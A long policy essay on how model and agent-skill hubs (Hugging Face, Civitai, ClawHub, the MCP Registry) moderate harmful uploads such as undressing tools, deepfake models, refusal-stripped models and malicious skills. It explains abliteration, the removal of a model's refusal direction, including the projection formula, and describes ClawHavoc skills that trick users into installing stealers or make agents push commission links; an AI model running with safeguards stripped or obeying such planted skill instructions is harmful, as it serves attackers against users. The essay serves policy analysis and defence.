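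A model can do things its developer never planned. Gorwa and Veale describe three things an operator could judge: what the publisher intended, what people have done with the model, and what they could do with it. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility without fault). Intentions are the easiest to check, since publishers usually describe their models, but a publisher can lie. To learn about actual misuse, the operator has to follow what happens outside its own site. If it judged models by what people could do with them, it would have to reject almost every capable one.

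Hugging Face faced this problem in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan. Kilcher had trained GPT-J on over 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hatred, then let the model post there more than 30,000 times. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, disliked the experiment but at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo. Researchers could have used it to build detectors for hate speech. But the staff, who had no written policy to apply, couldn't find a way to limit it to research and eventually blocked it completely.

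GitHub has made similar decisions about software for longer. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made clothed women appear naked, but kept a general face-swapping program whose developers told people not to misuse it. Enforcement was inconsistent, and several copies of DeepNude were on the site in late 2023.

GitHub faced a harder case in 2021, when it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected because they publish such code to test defences and because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub drafted a ban on malware that supported active attacks, consulted its users and settled on a narrower rule against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware in attacks. GitHub can check whether its servers are being used this way without guessing what each person who downloads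 the code will do.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face made consent a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Its current policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The consent wording suits pictures better than models, because a model that undresses people in images may contain no picture of any victim, and there is nobody to refuse consent until someone uses it.

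One Hugging Face rule does deal with what a model could do. Before uploading a model, publishers must take steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added the rule after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), raised concerns. eSafety can take action against Hugging Face if the company doesn't enforce it.

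Anyone can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A woman who finds a model of herself may not want that, but she can email the company instead. Staff can then ask the publisher for changes, lower the model's ranking, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, disable it or suspend the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*.

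Hugging Face does notify publishers in at least some cases. In another discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member told the owners of a Space, an app hosted on the site, that its gallery broke the rules. The owners could still edit the Space, and Hugging Face would reinstate it once they had removed the material or added safeguards. This is sensible for careless publishers, but it would give someone who built a tool to undress people a second chance to disguise it.

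A publisher who disagrees with a decision can complain by email, and one in the EU can then go to a certified dispute body outside the company. The policy sets no deadline for answering these complaints. Its copyright rules are more precise, so a photographer has a clearer procedure to follow than the woman in the photograph. If a publisher contests a copyright claim, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

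Hugging Face also lets publishers gate a model, so that users must accept the publisher's terms and share their contact details before they can download it. Meta went further with Llama 2 in 2023 and admitted only people on an approved list. Gating can work well only when the publisher is responsible, because the publisher decides whom to let in. Gorwa and Veale also noted that hubs did not verify the contact details, and suggested that gating might be "friction theatre".

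### Civitai and the payment companies

Many models used for sexual deepfakes are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that adjust a general image or video model to reproduce, for example, one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models on Hugging Face and Civitai for making deepfakes of identifiable people.

Civitai made such models easy to choose by showing sample pictures beside each one. Its 2023 rules banned showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" but still allowed models of them. A user could therefore combine a model of an actress with a model for pornography, even if each was acceptable by itself. Moderators reviewed new pictures of a real person only if the model's publisher had labelled it as depicting a real person. Somebody making illicit pornography was unlikely to do that. Civitai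 also let users offer rewards for models of particular people.

Bad publicity led to some changes. *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Civitai's own image generator had begun to reject prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. Civitai introduced the filter on the day that 404 Media published an investigation. But the filter did not affect models that people had already downloaded.

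In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from the companies that process its customers' card payments. It had begun charging for model training and other features in late 2023, so it had much to lose if it could no longer take cards. Gorwa and Veale had suggested that outsiders might use payments to pressure badly run hubs.

The payment companies got a result that journalists had not, but they make poor regulators. They want to protect their own business, and they don't have to listen to publishers or victims, or explain how they decide what to allow. A ban on every model of a real person also covers harmless ones, such as a model for putting a politician in a cartoon. Their pressure also works only on a hub that needs the payments they process.

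Users soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face sells computing and other services to businesses, so it probably depends less than Civitai on payments from people who want sexual images.

Hugging Face was also slow to act. The AI news site Transformer reported in July 2025, in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the models were still there more than a week later. One, aimed at making sexual images with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been on the site for almost five months. After Transformer sent the links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, and it did not ban the main uploaders.

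These were easy cases because many of the files had explicit names, a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and a public search tool helped people find the models. Hugging Face could have started with those accounts and searched the rest of the site for the same files. It told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report what they found.

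### Undressing tools on Hugging Face's own servers

In another Transformer article, on 25 June 2026, Shakeel Hashim reported that Hugging Face hosted undressing tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior US politicians. A month later the watchdog group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, a broader study by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026).

They first looked for safeguards by collecting up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and having a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% checked their output for explicit images, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

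Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested nine models that powered highly ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a short request to show the same person topless, without any attempt to trick the model. Seven of the nine produced the requested image.

To see what people wanted, the researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. They did not advertise these for sexual use, and they returned an error message instead of a picture to every user. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. In about 655 requests, or 83% of the sexual ones, users wanted to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95% of those cases. About 53 requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so a rule that protected only celebrities would not cover most of the harmful requests.

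The findings are serious, but narrower than some coverage suggested. The summary of *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, attributed this behaviour to most of Hugging Face's models. The researchers tested nine of the more than 2.9 million models on the site. They counted requests, not people, and did not know how many of the pictures showed real women. They called 73% a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual. But someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, which could have raised the figure.

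According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. That is true of models people download and run at home, but less convincing for Spaces, many of which run on Hugging Face's own servers. Each Space has its own code, so one filter might not fit them all, but Hugging Face could require every public image-editing Space to include a filter, and could test it before listing the Space. The few Spaces that did check their output mostly used a free filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The filter would also block consensual nudes, though people could still make those with a downloaded model.

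People could still use models they downloaded before the removal. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Shultz argues that removing pictures afterwards cannot stop people from making them, often with tools they have already downloaded.

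A hub can act before most people have the tool. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few sites, including Civitai. It estimates that thousands of people modify such models and millions use them, but only tens of sites distribute them. If those sites removed the worst models, they would hinder far more potential abusers than police could by pursuing users one at a time.

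### The dispute over abliterated models

Abliterated models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, are a harder case. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a program that removes refusals.

The technique comes from a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a pattern connected with refusing. If x is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some point, and r is the direction of this pattern with length 1, the altered model uses

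x − (r · x) r

in place of x. This subtracts the part of x that lies along r. The model then refuses much less, whatever the subject, but the change does not teach it anything new about hacking.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model, that its publisher had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same publisher's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up behind a gate, and the publisher boasted that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another publisher's version, described on the site as built for offensive cybersecurity, also stayed up. The creators of that version said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

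The policy does not settle the matter. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, but somebody who removes a model's refusals may not have that purpose. Still, if the advertisement for the October model was enough to prove a purpose, it is hard to see why the advertisement about ransomware was not.

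The main reason to remove these models is that Hugging Face makes them available to everyone. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a big difference between that and mass distribution. The models are also capable enough to help attackers. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in separate tests with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request.

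People also have lawful uses for a model that doesn't refuse. Security staff need to write attacks to test their own systems, and a model that refuses to discuss malware is little help to someone analysing it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". Nobody can tell from the weights whether the person who altered them wanted to break into a hospital or protect one. Even Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

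The effect of removal depends on how many people would misuse a ready-made model but not bother to make their own. The AI Forensics experiment suggests that many people would do this with undressing tools. No comparable count exists for cyberattacks, and an unskilled attacker would still need suitable hardware and some idea of what to do with the model's answers. The case for removing every abliterated model is therefore weaker than for removing undressing tools, though it will get stronger as models need less help from their users.

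### Requests from governments

Officials have mostly asked Hugging Face for information or better safeguards. Hassan gave the company until 20 August 2026 to explain how it reviewed Spaces and how many it had removed, but did not ask it to take down any particular model. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content.

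The closest known case to a government removing weights involves China's leader, Xi Jinping. In August 2023 Hugging Face received a request about a model that apparently made Xi sing. It published the request with parts blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether a government, a developer or an ordinary user sent it. Hugging Face removed the model based on the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". It also removed a related repository named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him, without publishing any request.

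In 2021, the Beijing Network Industry Association had asked GitHub to remove similar software, citing Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove it worldwide. Hugging Face's use of the licence made its decision look like a routine matter between a developer and a user. But almost any satire of a politician is political, so a hub that enforces such licences lets software developers decide what people may say with a model. Citing a rule may also hide who wanted the removal, as with Apple's removal of ICEBlock. Hugging Face keeps a public file of takedown notices, which would be more useful if it always showed what kind of body had sent each one.

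### What a workable rule could turn on

An operator could decide whether to remove a model based on its design, its marketing, its behaviour in tests or the people it depicts. Each criterion would settle some of these cases and get others wrong.

| Basis for removal | A case it settles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A program built to undress women | A general image editor that undresses people when asked |
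| Marketing | A model advertised for making ransomware | The same model under a neutral name |
| Tested behaviour | Image editors that undress people on request | A model that security staff use to test their own systems |
| Identifiable people | A sexual model of a named actress | A model that makes a politician sing |

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are "designed for" making sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage it. Moderators look at a project's configuration, advertising and instructions, the sites it links to, and the help its maintainers give. A publisher can't avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer against misuse, and GitHub can act before anyone has used the project against a victim.

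Hugging Face and Civitai could use the same approach for sexual models, with a stricter rule for identifiable people. If a model reproduces a real person, and if its name, samples or instructions show that it is for sexual images, the hub should disable it at once and restore it only if the publisher can prove that the person agreed. The publisher can prove consent much more easily than the victim can prove its absence. Non-sexual satire, such as a model that shows a politician singing, could stay.

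Tests are more useful for general tools, but a bad result need not lead to removal. An image editor that can undress people also has many innocent uses, so Hugging Face could leave its weights available for download but switch off its Space until the owner adds a filter. This would keep Hugging Face from making the pictures on its own servers, though a determined abuser could still make them elsewhere.

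A hub can remove a model advertised for ransomware or for breaking into other people's computers without examining the weights. It should not remove a model only because it is labelled "abliterated" or "offensive", since security companies use the second word for authorised attacks on their clients' systems. Publishers would soon word their advertisements more carefully, but that would at least make the models harder for would-be criminals to find. Hugging Face could also test the most capable models without refusals and keep those that write working attacks out of its rankings and hosted demos.

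Hugging Face needs to apply whatever rule it chooses to similar models at the same time. When it removed the GLM-5.3 model in October, it could have searched for other models whose publishers made the same claims and recorded a reason for each decision. The removed model's publisher could then have challenged a specific reason on appeal, and security researchers would have known which models they could still share.

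## ClawHub, a fast-growing marketplace for agent skills

Attackers filled ClawHub with malware only a few weeks after it opened, when it had hardly any checks to stop them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had been running for years when it faced its disputes over harmful models.

### From a weekend project to a foundation

ClawHub began as part of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps. The programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). OpenClaw grew faster than any earlier project on GitHub, but had no full-time staff of its own for its first months.

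In February 2026 Steinberger took a job at OpenAI and said he would hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, a US nonprofit, was founded on 8 July, according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on the jobs site Simplify.

The new legal form barely changed who decides. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation said that Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team at OpenAI, which is one of the foundation's main donors, though the University of Michigan gives more. The Chinese technology company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers whose work includes ClawHub. The foundation wants to be neutral ground for every AI company, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. But if an OpenAI competitor objected to the removal of its skill, an OpenAI employee could make the final decision.

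At first, ClawHub required only that new publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old. The operators seem to have raised the minimum since then, because a user's publishing guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives it as 14 days. They were still checking account ages in June, according to the release notes for ClawHub *0.19.0* (2026).

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first known malicious skill, a supposed trading bot, appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company. A few more followed over the next two days. Then, on 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

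*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent and describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills, or 12%, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills contained no malware themselves. Each had a professional-looking description whose prerequisites section told the user to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT thought technically skilled people were easy targets because they are used to installing extra components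 to get AI tools working.

The attackers chose names that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users and 34 for people who bet on Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped it. Of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign, two hid a back door in the middle of working code. Another posed as a weather tool and sent its author the file in which the agent kept its access keys.

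### Why the counts differ

On 5 February Antiy CERT reported 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts. Two accounts had published 90% of them, with 677 from hightower6eu and 390 from another account.

That is more than three times Koi's figure, but Koi counted only skills that were on the site during its audit. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository, so it could also count packages that moderators had already removed or that arrived after the audit. Koi raised its count to 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. That count was later than Antiy CERT's but still lower, so timing alone can't explain the difference.

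Researchers at Snyk, another security company, also searched a historical copy of ClawHub but confirmed only 76 malicious skills (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). They counted each combination of author and skill once, regardless of version. They included only cases that a person had confirmed, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. If Antiy CERT counted versions separately, that would further widen the gap between the two counts.

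Koi's 12% is a better estimate of the share of malware a user browsing ClawHub around 1 February would have found than the two-fifths obtained by dividing 1,184 by 2,857, since many of the 1,184 packages were never among the 2,857 skills. None of these figures measures the number of victims. On 5 February, 60 packages from one account were still online with a combined 14,285 downloads, but attackers can inflate download counts, and most of these skills did no harm unless somebody followed the instructions.

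### Reports, VirusTotal and more scanners

Steinberger quickly added a button for reporting skills. According to Antiy CERT, each signed-in user could have up to 20 reports open at once, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. This could work for a registry with few bad skills and many attentive users. But hiding the 386 skills uploaded on 31 January would have required reports from at least 58 people, even if they used their full allowance. Three people could also hide an honest competitor's skill, at least until a moderator reviewed it.

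By 3 February the project had also removed skills by hand, but two days later Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could still install eight of their 76.

Next, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, which compared it with known malware and had a language model summarise what the skill did. OpenClaw blocked skills that VirusTotal judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and approved the rest. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain English doesn't match any virus signature.

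On 1 June OpenClaw announced a more elaborate system, built with the chipmaker Nvidia. It kept VirusTotal and used two other scanners alongside it: a static analyser, which looks for dangerous patterns in code without running it, and Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. An AI agent called ClawScan then reviews all three results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

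OpenClaw said that every skill would go through these checks before publication, but OpenClaw's *Publishing* says only that new releases "may" stay out of normal installation until review finishes.

### Five skills that got through

In June 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block. Unit 42 had studied the registry from February to May, when ClawHub already used VirusTotal and an earlier version of ClawScan. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers.

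Two of the skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for market charts, and delivered password stealers to Macs. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, a trick that Koi had described more than three months earlier and that hundreds of skills had already used. Even so, one had passed ClawHub's checks, and the other had no verdict.

A skill called omnicogg carried malware from the original campaign in a form that scanners tend to skip. JFrog had disclosed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Somebody could have removed the skill just by reading JFrog's report, without better scanning.

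The remaining two contained no malware in the usual sense. money-radar gave financial advice but had the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from an outside server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which its operator could buy first at the lowest price.

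Unit 42 did not report how many skills it had checked, so its five cases don't tell us how much malware remained on ClawHub.

### Twice as many skills in three months

ClawHub kept growing while its operators added scanners. Xiong and Zhang estimated that it had 33,399 skills in March and counted 65,175 on 22 June, a rise of 95% in about three months. More than 26,000 of the skills visible in June dated from March, or about 850 a day. Growth then slowed, and the total was 68,096 in mid-July.

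In June, 77.86% of these skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. A newcomer could therefore learn almost nothing from other users about most of the catalogue. The figures are weak evidence of how many people checked the skills, since a user can star a skill without reading it, and a careful reader may leave neither a star nor a comment.

Many of the skills could do damage if they were malicious or faulty. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, such as running commands, using the network or reading passwords. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills, and signs of running commands in 58.08%. The signs were mostly matches for words and patterns, which don't show misuse, and many useful skills need at least one of these abilities.

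Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features that an operator might use to decide which skills to review first, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, could predict which skills would still be listed in July. None gave consistent results across their tests, and the association with downloads even changed direction. Staying listed isn't the same as being safe, but the result is a reason not to build a permanent trust score from numbers whose meaning can change within a few months.

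### What the scanners missed

In Xiong and Zhang's study, VirusTotal, a static analyser and a scanner based on a language model disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. All three flagged only 446 skills, while the language model alone flagged 15,874.

Two annotators judged 180 skills from a pool of only 276. The pool was small because the researchers could use only skills whose current files exactly matched a copy saved on 20 March. Eighty of the 180 had been flagged by at least one scanner, and the other 100 by none. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators marked 69 skills "flag" and 111 "do not flag".

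"Flag" meant only that a person should review the skill, for example over a privacy or money concern. The researchers then weighted the results to describe all 276 skills in the pool.

| Scanner | Sensitivity (share of skills needing review that it flagged) | Precision (share of its flags that were right) | Specificity (share of other skills it left alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
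| Static analyser | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the pool needed review. In a group of 100 such skills, the language model would flag 24 of the 39 that needed review, along with 11 of the 61 that didn't. The static analyser would make only three false alarms but find only eight of the 39. Using all three scanners together would still miss some skills, because the annotators thought 24.16% of the skills that none of them flagged needed review.

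VirusTotal's sensitivity is low partly because it mainly looks for malware, whereas the annotators were asked to find anything that deserved a person's attention. OpenClaw's own data on 67,453 skills show a similar difference. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious. This isn't an independent test, though, because ClawScan receives the other scanners' results before it gives its verdict.

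Xiong and Zhang's test was independent but small. Its pool was less than half of 1% of the registry and could include only skills that had not changed since 20 March. The scanners may do better or worse on skills published later.

### Comparing marketplaces

In a comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues, scanners marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These rates don't show which marketplace is safest, because each used different scanners and weak scanning can also produce a low rate. ClawHub used VirusTotal and a language model, Skills.sh used several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory used more than 50 fixed rules.

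The share of skills flagged within ClawHub also depends on the scanner. In OpenClaw's June data, SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of skills and the static analyser flagged 6.57%, almost the same range as across the three marketplaces.

The marketplaces also carry different kinds of skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills but in no more than 15.7% of those at either of the other two marketplaces. Scripts give a scanner more to flag, whether or not they are harmful.

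Using the same method on different marketplaces makes them easier to compare, but it isn't enough to rank them. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 2,362 skills from ClawHub and 3,947 from another marketplace, skillsmp. They found signs of malicious intent in 3.6% of ClawHub skills and 6.6% of skillsmp skills. But ClawHub did worse when they measured how much a skill exposed its user to harm, whatever its author intended: 65.6% of its skills carried some risk, compared with 39.0% on skillsmp. The samples weren't random, and ClawHub's rate of malicious intent had been 6.3% before the researchers added more of its skills. They declined to rank the two marketplaces. A fair ranking would need random samples, the same scanner and people to check its results.

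### Cheap measures against a campaign like ClawHavoc

Verifying publishers' identities would have made it harder for the people behind the twelve accounts to return to ClawHub after a ban. But identity checks cost money, put off hobbyists and fail when an attacker steals an honest publisher's account, as happened at npm. Identity checks also weren't needed to notice that the hightower6eu account had published 354 skills in a day.

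A limit on uploads would have taken less work, but a loose one would have achieved little. Another user's guide on ClawHub gives five new skills an hour as an example of a limit the registry may apply. At that rate, seven accounts could still publish 840 skills in a day. A limit of five a day per account would have cut the 386 skills uploaded on 31 January to at most 35.

Limiting the total would have worked better. If new publishers could list only five skills until a person had reviewed them, the twelve accounts could have listed only 44 of their 1,184 packages, based on Antiy CERT's figures for each account. To list them all, the attackers would have needed 237 GitHub accounts, each at least a week old. Honest publishers with large collections would have had to wait, and even 44 malicious skills could do a lot of harm if enough people found them.

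OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now forbids publishers from flooding ClawHub with near-identical skills or switching accounts to evade limits. This gives moderators clear grounds for a ban, but an automatic limit also works when no moderator is available.

A limit would also have kept human review manageable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommended holding every skill with a critical warning until a person had checked it. In early February, their scanner gave such warnings to 534 of 3,984 skills. At five minutes each, one person could have checked them in just over a working week. By June, ClawScan had marked 25,504 skills as suspicious, and checking those at the same pace would take one person about a year. The two scanners apply different standards, but the backlog had become too large for a small team to clear by hand.

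A delay before installation could have helped too. With a three-day wait, users could not have installed the skills uploaded on 31 January until 3 February, two days after Koi exposed the campaign. The handful uploaded from 27 to 29 January would still have become available by 1 February, but a week's wait would have blocked those too. Koi found the campaign by auditing skills that anyone could read, so ClawHub would have had to let researchers read the waiting skills before anyone could install them. It could exempt established publishers to let them release urgent fixes.

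ClawHub could have built both the limit and the delay in January, and neither depends on accurate scanning. They would do less against a skill like money-radar, whose publisher could pass every check and then change what the agent downloads. MCP servers have the same problem.

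## The MCP Registry, a catalogue run by several organisations

The people who built the MCP Registry did not intend it to catch such changes or to judge the servers it lists. They wanted a single public list that other catalogues, which they call subregistries, could copy and improve. Some subregistries are public marketplaces, and others are private lists that companies keep for their staff. When the Model Context Protocol project launched the registry in September 2025, it stressed that it did not want to detract from existing catalogues.

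### What the registry checks

Each entry is a short file that gives a server's name, a description of up to 100 characters, and either a package to install or a web address to connect to. Publishers can prove they own a name in four ways, according to *The MCP Registry Is the New App Store for Legal AI*, a guide from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. They can log in to GitHub through a browser, let an automated GitHub process identify itself (much as in trusted publishing), add a key to their web domain's public records, or put a file at a set address on their website. A package on npm must also contain the server's registry name, which stops people from listing someone else's package as their own.

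These checks show who controlled an account or domain when a version came out. They don't stop an attacker who registers a GitHub name that looks like a well-known company's or steals the company's account. Vaquill could not find out whether the registry ever rechecks a domain. Either way, anyone who buys an expired domain could pass the check and publish a new version under the old name.

The maintainers expect package registries and subregistries to look for malware. But *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that only 73.1% of the registry's version records named a package. Package registries such as npm and PyPI had nothing to scan for the rest. Most of those records presumably point to servers that run on the publisher's own machines, so only a subregistry could check them.

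### Who decides

A working group runs the registry under the Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* of April 2026. Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok lead the group, and the other two members are Bob Dickinson of TeamSpark and Preeti Dewani of Ravenmail. Adam Jones of Anthropic and Toby Padilla of GitHub helped launch the registry but are now emeritus members. Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft still back the registry, but none of the four active members listed in the charter works for them.

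Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, membership belongs to individuals, who keep it when they change jobs. A company therefore can't buy a seat, but it also doesn't have to replace an employee who stops participating. When the project first announced that it was developing the registry, it credited 16 people from at least nine companies. The group that runs the service is now small and meets for half an hour a week, though others can still contribute code.

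Several bodies stand above the working group:

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Registry Working Group | Daily operation and technical design |
| Core Maintainers | The working group's scope; they can overrule it by majority vote |
| Lead Maintainers | Final technical decisions and all the project's infrastructure |
| Governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation | The foundation's budget and which projects may join |
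| LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company | Approval of changes to the governance rules |

The two Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who helped create the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky. They can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The project's rules state who is entitled to an administrator account, which nobody had written down at RubyGems. The project also seems to update access when people leave. A proposal from May (Model Context Protocol, 2026) would remove Jones from the list of registry maintainers and let Dewani edit the code without becoming an administrator.

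In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation manages. Eight companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the new foundation's strategy and budget, The Stack reported. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 97 members in February. Its board allocates money and admits projects, but Model Context Protocol (2025) said that each project keeps full control of its technical direction and daily operations. OpenAI or Google therefore could not use the board to order the removal of a competitor's server and would have to persuade the maintainers.

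Model Context Protocol's *Working and Interest Groups* sets out how to resolve disagreements inside the working group. A proposal passes if no member objects within five days, or ten for a significant one. An objector has to suggest an alternative or explain what would settle the objection. The group then votes, with a quorum of half its active members. Routine matters need a simple majority, and changes to the group's scope need two thirds. If the vote doesn't settle the dispute, the Core Maintainers appoint one of themselves, who should not work for the same organisation as anyone involved. That person can give a binding answer or refer the question to all the Core Maintainers. Disputes over membership or authority go directly to the Core Maintainers.

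The procedure is sensible, but it depends on very few people. In a group of four, two would probably make a quorum. Anyone who disagrees with the Lead Maintainers has no further appeal within the project.

### Who pays for an unfinished service

It is harder to tell who pays for the registry. The foundation's board sets the budget, but neither the charter nor the governance rules set aside money for the registry. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a GitHub discussion from before the launch, one of the registry's developers said it had "no long term operational resourcing". Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) refer to the operator only as "we".

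The service would benefit from more staff time. Its charter sets a target of 99.9% uptime, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, but in April 2026 nobody had yet taken charge of automated monitoring. When Vaquill tested the registry in October, first requests took between 20 seconds and nearly three minutes, and some timed out.

The registry is also still in preview, more than a year after its launch. According to its documentation, the maintainers may make breaking changes or reset the data. In November, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed the preview among the project's milestones, but no general release. The charter gives no date for a stable version. Meanwhile, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 700 million times a month.

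If the registry closed, others could replace it more easily than they could replace RubyGems.org. Publishers put their entries in the public domain, so anyone may copy the whole catalogue. Publishers prove who they are through GitHub or a web domain, so they could do the same for a new operator without passwords from the old one. The software is open source, although the maintainers don't help other people run it.

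### What the maintainers remove

The Model Context Protocol moderation policy is broader than its short summary. Illegal content includes obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools. The ban on malware applies whatever the publisher's intentions, so a security researcher can't list a harmful server as a demonstration, even if it is clearly labelled. Spam includes listing one server repeatedly under different names, or listing a server that only returns advertising.

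The maintainers will not remove a server because it is badly written, has security holes, contains adult content or duplicates another. Most software has some faults, and four people could hardly judge which ones are serious in thousands of programs, so leaving up an insecure server is less careless than it may seem. The ban on hacking tools is harder to apply because companies use such tools to test their own systems, as the dispute over abliterated models showed. The maintainers would have to judge what a tool is for.

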